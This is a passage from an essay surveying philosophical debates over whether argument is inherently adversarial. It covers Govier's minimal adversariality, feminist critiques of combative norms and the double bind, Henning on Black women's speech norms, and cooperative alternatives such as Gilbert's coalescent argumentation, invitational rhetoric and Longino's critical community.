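Hundleby also sees a place for opposition, and denies only that controversy is a good model for all reasoning. Feminists in the consciousness-raising groups of the 1960s and 1970s shared their experiences, but they also had to challenge how members understood those experiences, including the tendency to blame themselves. Concepts such as sexual harassment and marital rape came partly out of that criticism.

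Casey thinks the dispute over the early steps comes from confusing beliefs with commitments. A belief is a psychological state, whereas a commitment is a public undertaking to defend a claim, along with its logical consequences. A person committed to the Earth's being round is also committed to its having a circumference, even if she has never thought about it.

If Govier's steps concern beliefs, Hundleby is right that they don't follow. If they concern commitments, the early steps do follow, but they show only that two claims are inconsistent. As Rooney pointed out, logicians already have words to describe inconsistency without calling anyone an opponent.

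### What Govier gave up and what she kept

In 2021 Govier called her own model flawed. Besides the two steps she had questioned from the start, she said she could certainly have questioned the move from step 3 to step 4, and even the one from step 2 to step 3. She also accepted that someone might doubt step 1, because people can construct an argument for a claim they don't hold, just to explore how one might justify it. She did not formally withdraw any step, but the only inference she did not question was the one from step 1 to step 2, which Hundleby had attacked.

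Govier still thinks that all argument is minimally adversarial, for a different reason. Anyone who argues for a conclusion is trying to support it, so she has to deal with objections, and in supporting it she denies the claims that conflict with it. This applies even when nobody answers. Someone who writes a letter to a newspaper doesn't know her readers, and most will never reply, but she would be wise to consider what they might say.

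Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe had tried to confine opposition to certain kinds of conversation. In 1995 they proposed that persuasion is only one type of dialogue, alongside inquiry, deliberation, negotiation, information-seeking and quarrelling. Govier replies that most of these contain elements of persuasion too. People inquiring into a claim consider objections and alternatives, and people deliberating weigh pros and cons, sometimes alone.

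Govier's new argument is better than the six steps, but it proves less. The letter-writer has no opponent and no role that sets her against anyone, so her letter doesn't fit Govier's 1999 definition of an adversarial practice. The argument shows only that claims can contradict each other, which Rooney had never denied.

### Can agreement be adversarial?

Casey thinks the opposition really is between people. In one of the two forms he distinguishes, people want something they can't both have, like two drivers after the last parking space. Argument as such isn't like this, because one person can hold a true belief without preventing others from holding it. People do use arguments to compete for status, but he says this doesn't make argument itself adversarial, just as baking competitions don't make eating cookies adversarial.

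In the other form, one person tries to compel another or to frustrate what she is doing. According to Casey, all argument about beliefs is adversarial in this sense, because nobody can choose what to believe. He offers his readers an ice cream to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, but they can't. Yet other people can change our beliefs by showing us evidence, and once we have listened, we may have no choice but to be convinced.

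Changing one's mind can also bring embarrassment, strain relations with people who still hold the old view, and require revising other beliefs that no longer fit. So a person who argues imposes burdens on her listener. These can be against the listener's will even if she agreed to the exchange, just as a chess player who agrees to a game still loses pieces against her will.

None of this requires the two people to disagree. Casey describes how, during the 2016 American presidential election, Russian "troll farms" used fake social media accounts to convince people that many others shared their views. The aim was to maintain and intensify those views. He suggests that arguments may be more dangerous to our friends than to our enemies, because our friends are more open to us.

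Casey's argument is weakest where it moves from a change that happens independently of someone's will to a change that someone is compelled to undergo. If I push a person aside, I overcome her resistance. But if I open the curtains and she sees that it is raining, she can't help believing it, and few people would call us adversaries, even if she then has to cancel a picnic. Casey could accept that we are adversaries in this case, since he means only that the exchange has a certain structure, but then the word applies to almost any sharing of information. His point that changing someone's beliefs can harm them still holds, and it is a useful warning to anyone who assumes that a friendly exchange must be harmless.

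### The self-refutation charge

In *Fallacy Theory, the Negativity Problem, and Minimal Dialectical Adversariality* (2017), Aikin modified Govier's view to answer her critics. In 2021 he turned the argument against those critics. He holds that reasons are contrastive, meaning that a reason for one option is always a reason for it rather than some alternative.

Kiš illustrates the idea with a choice of dinner. Someone who had vegan pizza yesterday and wants a change has a reason to choose a burger with meat over another vegan pizza, but that reason doesn't help them choose between the burger and vegan pasta.

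If reasons work like this, whoever gives reasons for a view also gives reasons against its rivals. Aikin concludes that giving reasons is adversarial, even when they are reasons against adversarialism. Two of the critics, Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby, argue that arguers should cooperate to find the best-supported position. Aikin asks whether they aren't trying to win their own debate with the adversarialists. He calls this "a performative self-refutation", but he makes the point almost in passing and concludes only that the critics are doing something odd.

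Kiš answers two versions of the charge. The first concerns the conduct of a critic of contests who attacks everyone who disagrees with him. Kiš replies that the critic's conduct doesn't affect whether his view is true, just as a smoker can be right about the dangers of smoking.

The second version is about giving reasons as such, and Kiš takes it more seriously. He grants that it succeeds against critics who try to defeat adversarialism in a zero-sum debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But he thinks the debate needn't be zero-sum. He cites the philosopher Katharina Stevens, who holds that a good arguer competes or cooperates depending on the situation. Anyone who asks when each style is appropriate can keep the best of both views.

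This answer is not quite enough. Stevens's view is incompatible with the view that argument is always adversarial, so any reason for hers is a reason against the other. Aikin could therefore bring the same charge against her. Kiš also concedes more than he has to. Aikin's premise about reasons shows, at most, that claims compete. The critics deny that competing claims make the people who hold them opponents, and Aikin's charge works only if we assume they are wrong. Bailin and Battersby can argue that adversarialism is false and still treat adversarialists as partners in inquiry.

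### The roles arguers take

Stevens and Cohen, who had earlier complained about the war metaphor, developed the idea of roles together in several papers. As Govier reports, they distinguish adversariality in the arguers' attitudes, in their stance towards each other, in the function of meeting challenges, and in the effect of persuading someone. A friendly person can take an opposing stance, and someone working alone can raise objections to her own view.

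Stevens and Cohen regard the opponent's function as indispensable. Without opposition, people convince themselves that they have weighed the reasons fairly when they haven't. The ideal opponent would be an "angelic devil's advocate", who raises the objections that matter and never goes too far. They say we need such angels but can't have them, because real people are biased and closed-minded.

Real people therefore have to divide the work. Kiš describes three of the roles that Stevens identifies. An advocate defends a conclusion chosen in advance, while the roles of deliberator and adjudicator are closer to what the critics of adversarialism want. Bailin and Battersby think arguers need only cooperation, but Stevens and Cohen defend the advocate's wish to win as long as it does not completely outweigh the aim of improving everyone's beliefs. Marc-Kevin Daoust also used a model from economics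 to calculate that, under his assumptions, arguers who care only about improving their beliefs do better if they are at least somewhat adversarial.

The theory of roles replaces the question of what argument is with the more practical question of who should do what. But it depends heavily on the arguers' judgment. Someone who is certain that she is right may not notice that the situation needs a deliberator.

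### Opposed moves and a shared aim

In *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?*, Dutilh Novaes (2020) looks for the source of adversariality outside the argument. She proposes that two people are adversaries if they actively pursue interests that can't both be satisfied, or if one gets more of what he wants only when the other gets less. This makes adversariality a matter of degree and relative to particular interests, so the same two people can be adversaries over one thing and allies over another. For example, two scientists may race to publish first and still both want the published result to be right.

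By this definition, people who share a goal need not be adversaries when they argue, even if they never agree. But two AI systems in a debate that only one can win would count as adversaries, however politely they wrote.

Dutilh Novaes mentions a case that shows how opposition and cooperation can coexist. In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a class discussing a formula for solids with flat faces. The number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is supposed to equal 2. This works for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof whose first step is to imagine that the surface is rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat.

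A student then produces a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another student protests that this isn't a proper polyhedron. The teacher instead finds the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube, which is stretching the surface flat. With one outer face removed, the inner surface is still closed and won't lie flat. So he restates the theorem to cover only solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed.

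Nearly every move in this exchange is an attack or a defence. But everyone in the class wants to know which solids obey the formula, and reaching the better theorem requires both the proof and the objection to it. Dutilh Novaes calls Lakatos's model a quintessential example of argument as joint action, comparable to dancing in pairs or singing a duet. Govier would presumably call the class minimally adversarial, and Casey would call it adversarial because the students change one another's beliefs, though they and Dutilh Novaes could agree about everything that happened in it.

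The example also partly supports Moulton. The hollow cube refuted the original theorem, but the class got a better one only because someone then asked why the proof had failed. Mathematicians also have an advantage over philosophers here, since they agree much more about when a step in an argument is wrong.

*Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation* finds a similar arrangement in Aristotle's account of dialectic, in which one person questions and the other defends a thesis. They share the "common work" of testing ideas and inquiring into them, and Aristotle warns that neither can make it succeed alone. If one stops cooperating, for instance by becoming abusive, the exchange becomes purely adversarial.

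Dutilh Novaes borrows Aikin's idea of proportional adversariality and holds that an argument may be as adversarial as the conflict that people bring to it. When interests already clash, as they often do in disputes about social justice, insisting on cooperation can hide the conflict without resolving it. Besides being too adversarial, an exchange can be not adversarial enough, for example when powerful people deflect a justified complaint by objecting to its tone, or when less powerful people don't feel safe enough to speak.

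## Does adversarial argument exclude people, and does politeness cure it?

Critics of adversarial argument often fail to separate a claim about justice from a claim about truth. The first is that combative norms unfairly keep some people out of a discussion, or lead listeners to discount what they say. The second is that a group that argues this way reaches worse conclusions. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, whom Rooney quotes, makes both claims. She thinks many women find it uncomfortable when philosophers set out to destroy a speaker, and that this is also a bad way to do philosophy.

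Replying to a column by Jo Wolff, the American philosopher Brian Leiter argued that how teachers should treat students has no bearing on whether philosophers should be combative with their peers. "Insofar as truth is at stake," he wrote, "combat seems the right posture!" Crooked Timber's *Against (most) aggression in philosophy* (2013) answers that this would need a good reason to believe that combat leads to truth more reliably than cooperation does. Critics of combat likewise need a reason to believe that it leads to truth less reliably, since unfairness to some participants doesn't show that the group gets more answers wrong.

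### How exclusion could cost a group the truth

The writer Rebecca Solnit mentioned at a dinner that Women Strike for Peace, an antiwar group founded in 1961, had helped bring down the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted communists in the United States. A man at the table sneered that the committee no longer existed by then and that no women's group had played such a role. Solnit had drawn on documents and interviews about the group for a book, but the man was so scornful that arguing with him seemed futile and likely to bring more insults. Hundleby tells the story to show how a woman's polite remark can meet aggression that she can't effectively return.

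If Solnit let the matter drop, the other guests may have gone home believing the man. If one of them had known the history and spoken up, he would have treated Solnit just as badly, but the others would have learned the truth. So exclusion makes a group's conclusions worse only if the person who falls silent knows something relevant that nobody else is ready to say. This seems likely in philosophy if Moulton is right that some philosophical positions depend on experience. A group that drives out people with different lives will then lose objections that the remaining members wouldn't think of.

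People may also raise an objection and be ignored. Hundleby writes that discussants ignore women's suggestions unless a man repeats them, though she cites no study for this. When a man repeats the suggestion, the group gets the idea but credits the wrong person, which is unjust, though the group loses little more than time.

Politeness can also keep people from raising objections. The surgeons in Heath's post on In Due Course never tell a speaker what they think of a bad talk. Whether adversarial or polite discussion leaves more objections unspoken is an empirical question.

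### The double bind

Moulton observed that people admire aggression in men and dislike it in women. Burrow argues in *Verbal Sparring and Apologetic Points* (2010) that this puts women in philosophy in a double bind. She takes the term from the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye, who uses it for constraints that penalise members of a group whichever option they choose. A woman who argues aggressively may show that she is a good philosopher, but people will call her cold, rude or bitchy. If she doesn't, they will think she is nice but not a good philosopher.

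Moulton suggested that polite, hesitant speech can be a sign of power. Burrow replies that this doesn't seem to hold for women, because men and women learn different kinds of politeness. In the sociolinguistic research she cites, men can insult, interrupt and contradict each other in a friendly way, and the competition strengthens their bond. Women's politeness relies on hedges such as "sort of" and "I guess", on questions such as "Do you see?", and on attention to the other person's interests. Women who speak this way secure cooperation by deferring to the listener. Burrow therefore doubts that cooperative argument is any better for women, since cooperating in the expected way makes them look subordinate.

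A woman can try to assert her authority instead, but this may backfire, because a speaker who has to keep defending her authority has already lost some of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, having authority partly means not always having to defend what one says.

The philosopher Quill Kukla, publishing as Rebecca Kukla, called a related problem "discursive injustice". When a woman speaks with authority in an expert discussion, listeners may treat her as asking for permission to take part. If she argues well and confidently, she can come across as arrogant, even though an accepted participant who argued the same way would be considered skilled.

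Burrow cites evidence on how women speak. William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins analysed over 150 hours of courtroom testimony and found that women used more hedges, tag questions and similar features than men. But some women used few of them and some men used many, so O'Barr and Atkins called this "powerless language" rather than women's language. Later studies by Candace West and Nicola Woods, which controlled for gender and status, suggested that gender has an effect of its own. Women in powerful positions still spoke more deferentially than men, and other speakers interrupted and dominated them. Burrow thinks that gender and power are too intertwined for anyone to identify a single cause.

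These studies support the claim that women speak more deferentially and get interrupted, even when they hold power. They don't show that listeners penalise an aggressive woman more than an equally aggressive man, which is the other half of the double bind. To test that, researchers could have a man and a woman deliver the same argument in the same manner and ask listeners to rate both the argument and the speaker.

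### Does the critique stereotype women?

Some feminists worry that this critique repeats the old stereotype that women are too gentle for hard argument. Hicks associates the worry with Kukla and with Louise Antony, an American philosopher. According to Burrow, Antony accepts that many women find philosophical argument alienating, and that the people who prevail are often those willing to shout loudest and talk longest. But Antony and many of her female students found it profoundly empowering to learn the tools of philosophical analysis. They could argue as they liked without having to be nice. Making philosophy gentler for women's sake might take away something these women value.

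In a 2013 interview with Marshall in *the relentless naturalist*, Kukla called the idea that philosophy's argumentative style puts women off "crap" and said it rests on "anecdotes that are hopelessly distorted by stereotypes and biases". Kukla thought most people of any gender find such argument difficult and somewhat threatening, while a tiny number of women and men thrive on it. Kukla also thought that changing the style would harm philosophy, and saw no reason to think it would bring in more women.

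Kukla can hold this view and still believe in discursive injustice, because women may enjoy a fierce argument as much as men do yet get a worse reception when they join one. The stereotyping objection applies to claims about what women like or do well, so it is much weaker against the double bind, which mainly concerns how listeners respond.

Rooney tries to make the feminist case without relying on gender differences. She doubts that men prefer abstract arguments and women prefer contextual ones. In her logic classes, she has taught hundreds of students to construct deductive proofs and noticed no difference between men and women. She also questions a well-known contrast from research on moral reasoning, in which men appeal to abstract principles and women attend to relationships. She argues that picking out the relationships and responsibilities in a situation is also a way of abstracting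 from it, just as picking out people's rights is.

Rooney also warns feminists against celebrating a cooperative style as women's own. If women hesitate to defend a position because they have learned to doubt their authority, feminists should try to remove the cause.

She does take seriously the claim that men and women differ in how comfortable they are with combat, for which she has anecdotal evidence. But since some women are comfortable with it and some men aren't, she asks more generally whether skill in adversarial argument, especially in live discussion, counts for more in a philosopher's career than it should. She has heard many teachers say that their best papers came from students who rarely or never spoke in class.

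This version of the complaint avoids the stereotype, and a department could act on it by giving written work more weight. But it applies equally to quiet men, so it can't by itself explain why philosophy has so few women. Rooney's explanation relies on the discipline's history of picturing reason as in battle with femininity.

### What the participation figures can show

Rooney's figures, mostly from before 2010, confirm that philosophy has unusually few women. Women made up about 20% of academic philosophers in the United States and Britain, but close to 40% of academics in most other humanities and social sciences. In 2006–07, women earned 31% of American bachelor's degrees in philosophy, compared with 41% in history, 45% in mathematics, 60% in biology and 69% in English.

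Comparisons with other subjects don't clearly show that adversarial argument keeps women out of philosophy. Women made up close to half of law school admissions in many places, although law trains people to oppose each other. Mathematics depends on deductive proof more than philosophy does, and it had a larger share of women. Even literary scholars are combative in print. Rooney cites Olivia Frey, who looked at papers published between 1977 and 1985 in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association of America, and found only two that were not adversarial in some way.

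Rooney infers that philosophy may have a distinctive kind of adversariality. She could be right, since an attack in a journal is easier to bear than one in a crowded room. But to test this explanation, someone would have to measure that adversariality separately. Otherwise philosophers would be citing the shortage of women as evidence for the adversariality that is supposed to explain it.

Helen Beebee, then director of the British Philosophical Association, remembered being terrified as a doctoral student that the audience at her seminar papers would leave her "intellectually beaten to a pulp". She could easily imagine others deciding against such a career. Her impression was that roughly equal numbers of men and women earned good philosophy degrees in Britain, but that women's numbers fell at the master's level and again at the doctorate. A drop at these stages fits her explanation fairly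 well.

In the United States, however, women were already a minority among philosophy graduates, most of whom had presumably never given a research talk. Kukla thinks philosophy loses the most women between introductory courses, which many women take, and applications to graduate school. Combative classes could be responsible, but so could other things.

One proposed reason women leave philosophy is harassment. Kukla suspects that professors and male students who proposition and belittle women drive out many more of them than conferences that invite disproportionately many male speakers do. Family responsibilities may also make it riskier for women to spend their twenties on very low pay and then move repeatedly for work. In a 2009 piece in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Regan Penaluna blamed sexism and misogyny in the classic texts. Sally Haslanger's study of seven leading philosophy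 journals from 2002 to 2007 suggested gender bias in how they evaluate papers.

In Canada, women held close to 30% of permanent and tenure-track philosophy posts in 2008–09. Rooney thinks this probably resulted from recommendations that the Canadian Philosophical Association adopted in the early 1990s. If so, policy can considerably increase a profession's share of women, though the figures don't show whether Canadian philosophers also argue more gently.

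None of these figures measures how combative a department is, so they can't separate the effect of adversarial style from other causes. A better test would compare sections of the same introductory course, with the same teacher and readings but different rules for discussion, and record which students took another philosophy course. It would not show whether one section's discussions reached better conclusions than the other's.

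### Whose manners count as polite?

Kukla wished philosophers would worry somewhat less about the shortage of women and more about the far greater shortage of non-white and working-class people. Tempest Henning (2018) argues in *Bringing Wreck* that the gentle, cooperative style feminist theorists of argument recommend as women's alternative to the adversary method mostly reflects the manners of white women.

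Henning gives interruption as an example. The feminist philosopher Maryann Ayim treated it as an exercise of power, and thought that conversation could hardly continue if everyone did it. Henning wonders whether Ayim had ever heard a group of Black women talking. While a woman makes her case, her friend may keep breaking in with "uh-huh" or "I hear you" to show that she is listening, and silence would be rude. According to the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, people see refusing to join in as "cheating", especially when the person refusing disagrees.

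Henning also discusses "talking with attitude". The linguist Denise Troutman surveyed Black women about it, and some described it as just their way of communicating, others as a sign of confidence, knowledge or resistance. They didn't approve of it in every setting. One said she would avoid it at work if most of her colleagues weren't Black women, because it would play into a stereotype and damage her standing. Henning herself was once accused of demeaning a white conference presenter by calling her "girl", which is friendly in Henning's own community.

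Henning (2021) describes a longer case in *I Said What I Said*. She asked her aunt Sherry why the family called Sherry "Baby Alice" when Sherry was older than her cousin Deborah. Sherry said she enjoyed the privileges of being the baby, and Deborah answered that people who get special treatment can't do anything for themselves. But both women addressed their remarks to Henning, as if the other weren't at the table. Deborah mimicked Sherry and called her "it". Henning's grandmother finally scolded Henning for starting the trouble.

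This is "signifying", a practice in African American English that uses irony, exaggeration and indirect insult. It breaks two rules that many argumentation theorists accept, that arguers should keep a pleasant tone and speak directly to each other. Govier values direct address because it lets people challenge one another and hear the reply. In Henning's community, switching to direct speech with someone who understands signifying can mean that the speaker wants nothing to do with that person.

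Henning acknowledges that the jabs in signifying sting, and that Sherry and Deborah were really trying to get the better of each other, though with deep affection. She also admits that she began the conversation to collect examples. One family's argument can't show how common the practice is, but it is a good counterexample to the claim that a pleasant tone and direct address are signs of respect everywhere.

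Henning is less fair to some of the feminists she criticises. She says that under their model no situation warrants hostility, but Rooney allows that some arguments about what to do may need to be somewhat adversarial, and Ayim accepted confrontation as a way to change a combative culture. Henning also quotes Burrow's description of feminine politeness as if it were a recommendation, but Burrow explicitly declines to recommend cooperative argument to women and says the politeness she describes is a white, middle-class stereotype.

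### Keeping the opposition without the rudeness

Govier proposed keeping minimal adversariality, the opposition that disagreement itself involves, and using politeness to remove the hostility. Burrow and Hundleby show that the same conduct can count as polite in a man and rude in a woman, so a rule of politeness may enforce the double bind. Henning adds that such a rule would force many Black women to code-switch, replacing their own way of speaking with the dominant one. Following the writer Vershawn Ashanti Young, she considers this oppressive when people have no real choice.

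However, Govier's list of hostile behaviour includes misrepresenting people and failing to listen to them, as well as name-calling and animosity. Name-calling can be affectionate in one community and insulting in another, but misrepresenting an opponent's view damages an argument anywhere, because the group then discusses an objection that nobody made. Henning's defence of talking with attitude depends on this difference, because she says a woman can't do it well unless she knows the subject and has followed what others have said. So Govier could keep her requirements to listen and to represent others accurately, and leave tone to the people involved.

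Henning would go further and ask when hostility is warranted. She doubts that anyone should brainstorm with people who advance oppressive arguments and practices. She thinks teaching others about Black women's manners would help but would not be enough, because Black feminism opposes the status quo and the models she criticises rule out an oppositional stance.

Hundleby sees more promise in formal procedures such as Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings, because they are more specific than everyday politeness and override it. A chair who gives each person a turn can protect a woman others would have interrupted. But the same chair might silence the friend who calls out "I hear you", so a group would have to decide which interruptions its rules are meant to stop.

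## What cooperative methods have been proposed instead?

A cooperative method needs a goal other than winning, as well as rules for discussion. Robert's Rules of Order determine who speaks and for how long, but a meeting can follow them and still be a contest. Moulton suggests that philosophers look at an argument's place in a system of ideas and at the experience behind it, but these suggestions don't amount to a procedure. Other writers have proposed procedures, which differ most over the role criticism should have.

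### Different conversations, different rules

Walton and Krabbe distinguish types of dialogue by how they begin, what each participant wants and what the dialogue as a whole should achieve. Govier disputed their list of types.

A persuasion dialogue begins with a conflict of opinion. For example, a teacher thinks teenagers would learn more if school started later, and a parent doubts it. Each tries to convince the other, and a good move is an argument from premises the other already accepts. The dialogue ends when the teacher gives up her view or the parent gives up her doubts.

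An inquiry begins with ignorance. Nobody at the school knows whether a later start helps, so they gather evidence together and accept a statement only once they have established it. They stop when they have proved the point or found that the evidence can't settle it. Ideally, they are careful enough never to have to retract anything. This standard seems too strict for philosophy, where people often withdraw premises they once accepted.

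Deliberation begins with a practical problem, such as a school having to set a timetable by June. Participants help by proposing a solution or pointing out a consequence that the others have overlooked. Deliberation ends with a decision, even if some people would have preferred a different one.

Walton uses these types to explain why the same move can be fair in one conversation and unfair in another. A threat to walk out is normal in a negotiation, but it isn't a reason to believe anything. A teacher trying to persuade the parent may leave out a study that goes against her, though in an inquiry that omission would undermine the work. One could restate Moulton's complaint as the charge that philosophers conduct inquiries as if they were persuasion dialogues. But people can't tell from the types alone which kind of conversation they are in, and a philosophy seminar may be several kinds at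 once.

### Coalescent argumentation

Michael Gilbert, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, wants to change the goal of arguing. In *Feminism, Argumentation and Coalescence* (1994), he criticises what he calls the Critical-Logical model, which teaches students to look for faults in an argument without considering who is making it or why. He wants students to ask what they *must* disagree with instead of what they *can* disagree with.

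Gilbert treats an argument as a sign of a "position-cluster", the set of beliefs, attitudes, feelings and intuitions that lead someone to hold a view. In *Coalescent Argumentation*, he compares the stated position to the tip of an iceberg, with the person's goals among the things below the surface. Besides the logical mode of arguing, he recognizes emotional, physical and "kisceral" modes, the last of which covers hunches and intuitions. In one of his examples, a man comes home in a foul mood and snaps that he is fine. His wife silently pours him a drink and massages his neck until he admits that he may be a bit tense. Gilbert counts this as an argument, carried on mostly in the physical mode.

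Bailin (1999), in *Truth and Reconciliation*, sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. The two people explore each other's positions, including what each wants from the exchange, from the relationship and more generally.
2. They look for what their positions have in common.
3. They start from these points and try to merge the positions in a way that satisfies as many goals as possible.

Suppose a couple can't agree on a holiday because he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. They then learn that he dreads a long drive and she wants to walk, so they choose a coastal path near home. A good move in this exchange reveals a goal or shows that two goals don't conflict. The disagreement resolution protocol that Jiang and colleagues proposed for AI systems also begins with a search for the source of the disagreement.

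In *Agreement*, Gilbert notes that in the classical view an argument ends when people agree that a claim is true. The couple who disagreed about whether the sea is better than the mountains never reached such an agreement. Gilbert replaces the claim with the position, which contains much more than any single statement.

Gilbert also rejects the belief that the best view wins a properly conducted contest. He points out that racism and sexism have survived far too long for that to be true, and that arguers are never equal. This is a fair objection to trusting contests, but racism has also survived because people who agreed about it saw no need to discuss it.

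Gilbert admits that agreement is not always possible, because every issue has its fanatics. But calm people can also fail to agree. Suppose one philosopher thinks that a person can survive the death of her body and another thinks that nobody can. They may discover why the question matters to each of them, and even agree about funerals, but there is no position halfway between their claims. In such cases, Gilbert's method can help them understand each other, which he also values, but any merged position would have to be about something else.

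### Agreeing on a bad argument

Sharon Bailin, one of the two critics of adversarialism whom Aikin accused of trying to win their own debate, tested Gilbert's method by applying it to her own disagreement with him. She began by listing both sides' goals, including her wish to criticise him without harming their friendship.

Part of the disagreement between Gilbert and Bailin disappeared. Gilbert had described the critical model as an attempt to defeat opposing arguments, but Bailin thinks its aim is to concede to the strongest argument, whoever makes it. They also agreed that most positions are partly right and partly wrong.

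But Bailin found no step in Gilbert's procedure that requires anyone to ask whether an argument is good. She imagines a white supremacist who persuades a doubter that there is a global Jewish conspiracy. He cites as evidence that many business owners and politicians are Jewish, and that a neo-Nazi tract describes the plot. The two could explore their goals, find common ground and reach a consensus without breaking any of Gilbert's rules.

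Gilbert's idea that each mode of arguing has its own standards raises a similar problem. An astrologer can say that the position of the planets is relevant to a financial decision, because by astrological standards it is. Bailin will count a hunch as a reason, but she wants to know how good a reason it is. Someone's distrust of a business partner deserves some weight if she has usually judged people well, but not if she distrusts everyone.

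Gilbert suggests that finding the truth may be a high priority for the people arguing. Bailin points out that this makes truth optional. That hardly matters for the couple's holiday, since they only have to be happy with the result, but it is a serious defect in a method for philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen has a related worry that making agreement the goal can silence discussion and stop philosophers from inquiring further.

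Godden (2003) defends Gilbert in *Arguing at Cross-Purposes*, and argues that Gilbert's critics pay too little attention to how real arguments depend on their situation. But knowing more about the white supremacist's situation would explain why he believes in the conspiracy without making his evidence any better.

The exercise affected how Bailin wrote. She says that stating her own goals made her try harder to restrain her biases, and that she looked more for common ground and took a more conciliatory tone. Otherwise she worked much as she would have anyway. This is weak evidence for or against Gilbert's method, because it is one philosopher's report on one paper and Gilbert designed the method for people talking to each other.

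It may be possible to keep what is useful in Gilbert's method and add the missing step. Miller, in *A Feminist Defense of the Critical-Logical Model*, argues that Gilbert confuses critical skills with the aggressive way men often use them, and that people can keep the skills without the aggression. She also thinks Gilbert's interest in the arguer's situation makes for better criticism. Her example is the dispute between conventional and holistic doctors. Anyone judging it should want to know whether the conventional doctors rely mainly on research that drug companies paid for.

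Miller is right that the funding is relevant, but it only helps a critic decide where to look for mistakes. Somebody still has to check whether the treatment works.

### Invitational rhetoric

Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin, two American communication scholars, went further than Gilbert. In their 1995 article "Beyond Persuasion", they objected to persuasion itself, because they thought trying to change others often involves a wish to control them. They proposed an "invitational rhetoric" in which speakers treat others as equals, assume that everyone has inherent worth, and let people decide for themselves.

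In practice, one person offers her perspective by saying what she believes and how she came to believe it, without urging anyone to agree. The others ask questions to understand her better, and may offer their own perspectives in the same way. Everyone has to feel safe from ridicule and free to disagree. The exchange succeeds if they come to understand each other, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

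For example, a nurse who opposes assisted dying might describe a patient who begged to die and was later glad to be alive. A doctor who supports it might describe a patient who begged to die and never became glad to be alive. Both could learn something they would have missed if they had been preparing a reply.

However, this method can protect weak claims. If the nurse also cites a false statistic, the doctor can ask where it came from or mention the figure he knows. If she repeats hers, he can't press the point without trying to persuade her. Foss and Griffin could accept this, since they offered invitational rhetoric as one option among others. But then people who want to find out whether a claim is true will often need another method.

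The method also works badly when the participants lack the equality it assumes. A tenant can explain her perspective to her landlord, and he can understand it and still evict her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nina Lozano-Reich and Dana Cloud for the view that some social change may require uncivil communication.

### Longino's critical community

Helen Longino, an American feminist philosopher of science, asks in her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge* under what conditions criticism makes a community's beliefs more objective, and she doesn't call for less of it.

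Her answer begins with a gap between evidence and theory. Scientists can't tell from their data alone what the data are evidence for, so they have to rely on background assumptions. In one of her examples, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men had driven human evolution took chipped stones as evidence of hunting. Others, who thought that gathering by women had mattered more, took such stones as evidence that women had made tools to collect and prepare plants. Closer study of the stones could not settle the disagreement.

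People seldom notice assumptions like these, because the assumptions seem obvious to them. Someone who doesn't share an assumption is more likely to spot it. Longino concludes that objectivity belongs primarily to communities, and that they can have more or less of it. It depends on what she calls transformative criticism, which can change what the community believes. For criticism to have this effect, she sets four conditions:

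1. There must be recognised public places, such as journals and conferences, where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Critics and the people they criticise must share some standards to which the critics can appeal.
3. The community's beliefs must change over time in response to criticism.
4. Qualified members must have equal intellectual authority, so that no view prevails just because powerful people hold it.

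Criticism can fail in different ways, depending on which condition is missing. Heath's surgeons keep their criticism out of public discussion. Without shared standards, a critic can say that she dislikes a conclusion but can't show its author what is wrong with it. The third condition rules out seminars where speakers thank everyone for their objections and then publish the paper unchanged. Longino doesn't expect people to recant whenever someone criticises them, since they may have a good answer, but they can't ignore the criticism.

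Solnit was free to speak at the dinner, but she didn't have the equal authority that the fourth condition requires. Longino's own examples include Soviet biology under Stalin, where political support kept Trofim Lysenko's theories dominant. She also thinks science violated this condition by excluding women and racial minorities, who might have questioned what everyone else assumed.

In the kind of community Longino describes, anyone qualified can speak, including uninvited critics. A good contribution exposes an assumption or answers a criticism by the community's shared standards. The exchange never ends for good, but the community can accept a claim for the time being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her account has both collaborative and adversarial elements. An adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree design a test together, combines the two on a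 small scale.

Longino also has an answer to the problem that shared assumptions pose for Heath, because she thinks it matters who the critics are as well as how hard they try. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she asks communities to cultivate dissenting points of view instead of merely tolerating them.

Longino's conditions raise their own problems. A group could exclude awkward critics by calling them unqualified, but if it admitted everyone, it might have to keep answering flat-earthers indefinitely. She later called her fourth condition "tempered" equality, which gives expertise some weight, but people will still disagree about who has expertise. A critic who rejects most of the group's standards also has little to appeal to, and Moulton made the same point about debaters who share no premises.

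Longino was writing about science, but extending her account to philosophy seems reasonable, because philosophers also need background assumptions to get from a judgment about a case to a general theory. But they have fewer agreed standards than scientists do, so her second condition may be the hardest for them to meet.

### One question, three procedures

The question of whether adult children owe their parents care in old age can illustrate how each method works, though an invented example can't show which is most reliable.

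In an adversarial exchange, a defender claims that children owe their parents care as repayment for their sacrifices. Her opponent asks her to imagine a stranger who pays for a child's piano lessons for ten years, unasked, and then sends a bill. The child may owe him thanks but surely not the money, and no child asks to be raised either. The defender replies that the debt arises only when someone provides what a person can't live without. Her opponent points out that a firefighter does this too, yet the people she rescues don't have to nurse her when she is old, because she was doing her duty, as the parents were.

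After two rounds, the defender knows why the simple debt theory is doubtful. A benefit doesn't automatically create a debt if nobody asked for it or if the giver had a duty to provide it. But neither side has learned whether children owe care for some other reason, such as love or a shared history.

In a coalescent exchange, Ruth says that children owe their parents care and Daniel says that they don't. As they explore their positions, Ruth explains that she gave up a job to nurse her father. She is afraid that without such a duty she was a fool to do it, and that old people will end up alone. Daniel left a violent home at seventeen and doesn't want anyone to tell him to go back. Neither cares much about debts. They agree that children of loving parents have strong reasons to help, that nobody owes care to a parent who abused them, and that the state should look after old people who have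 no one else.

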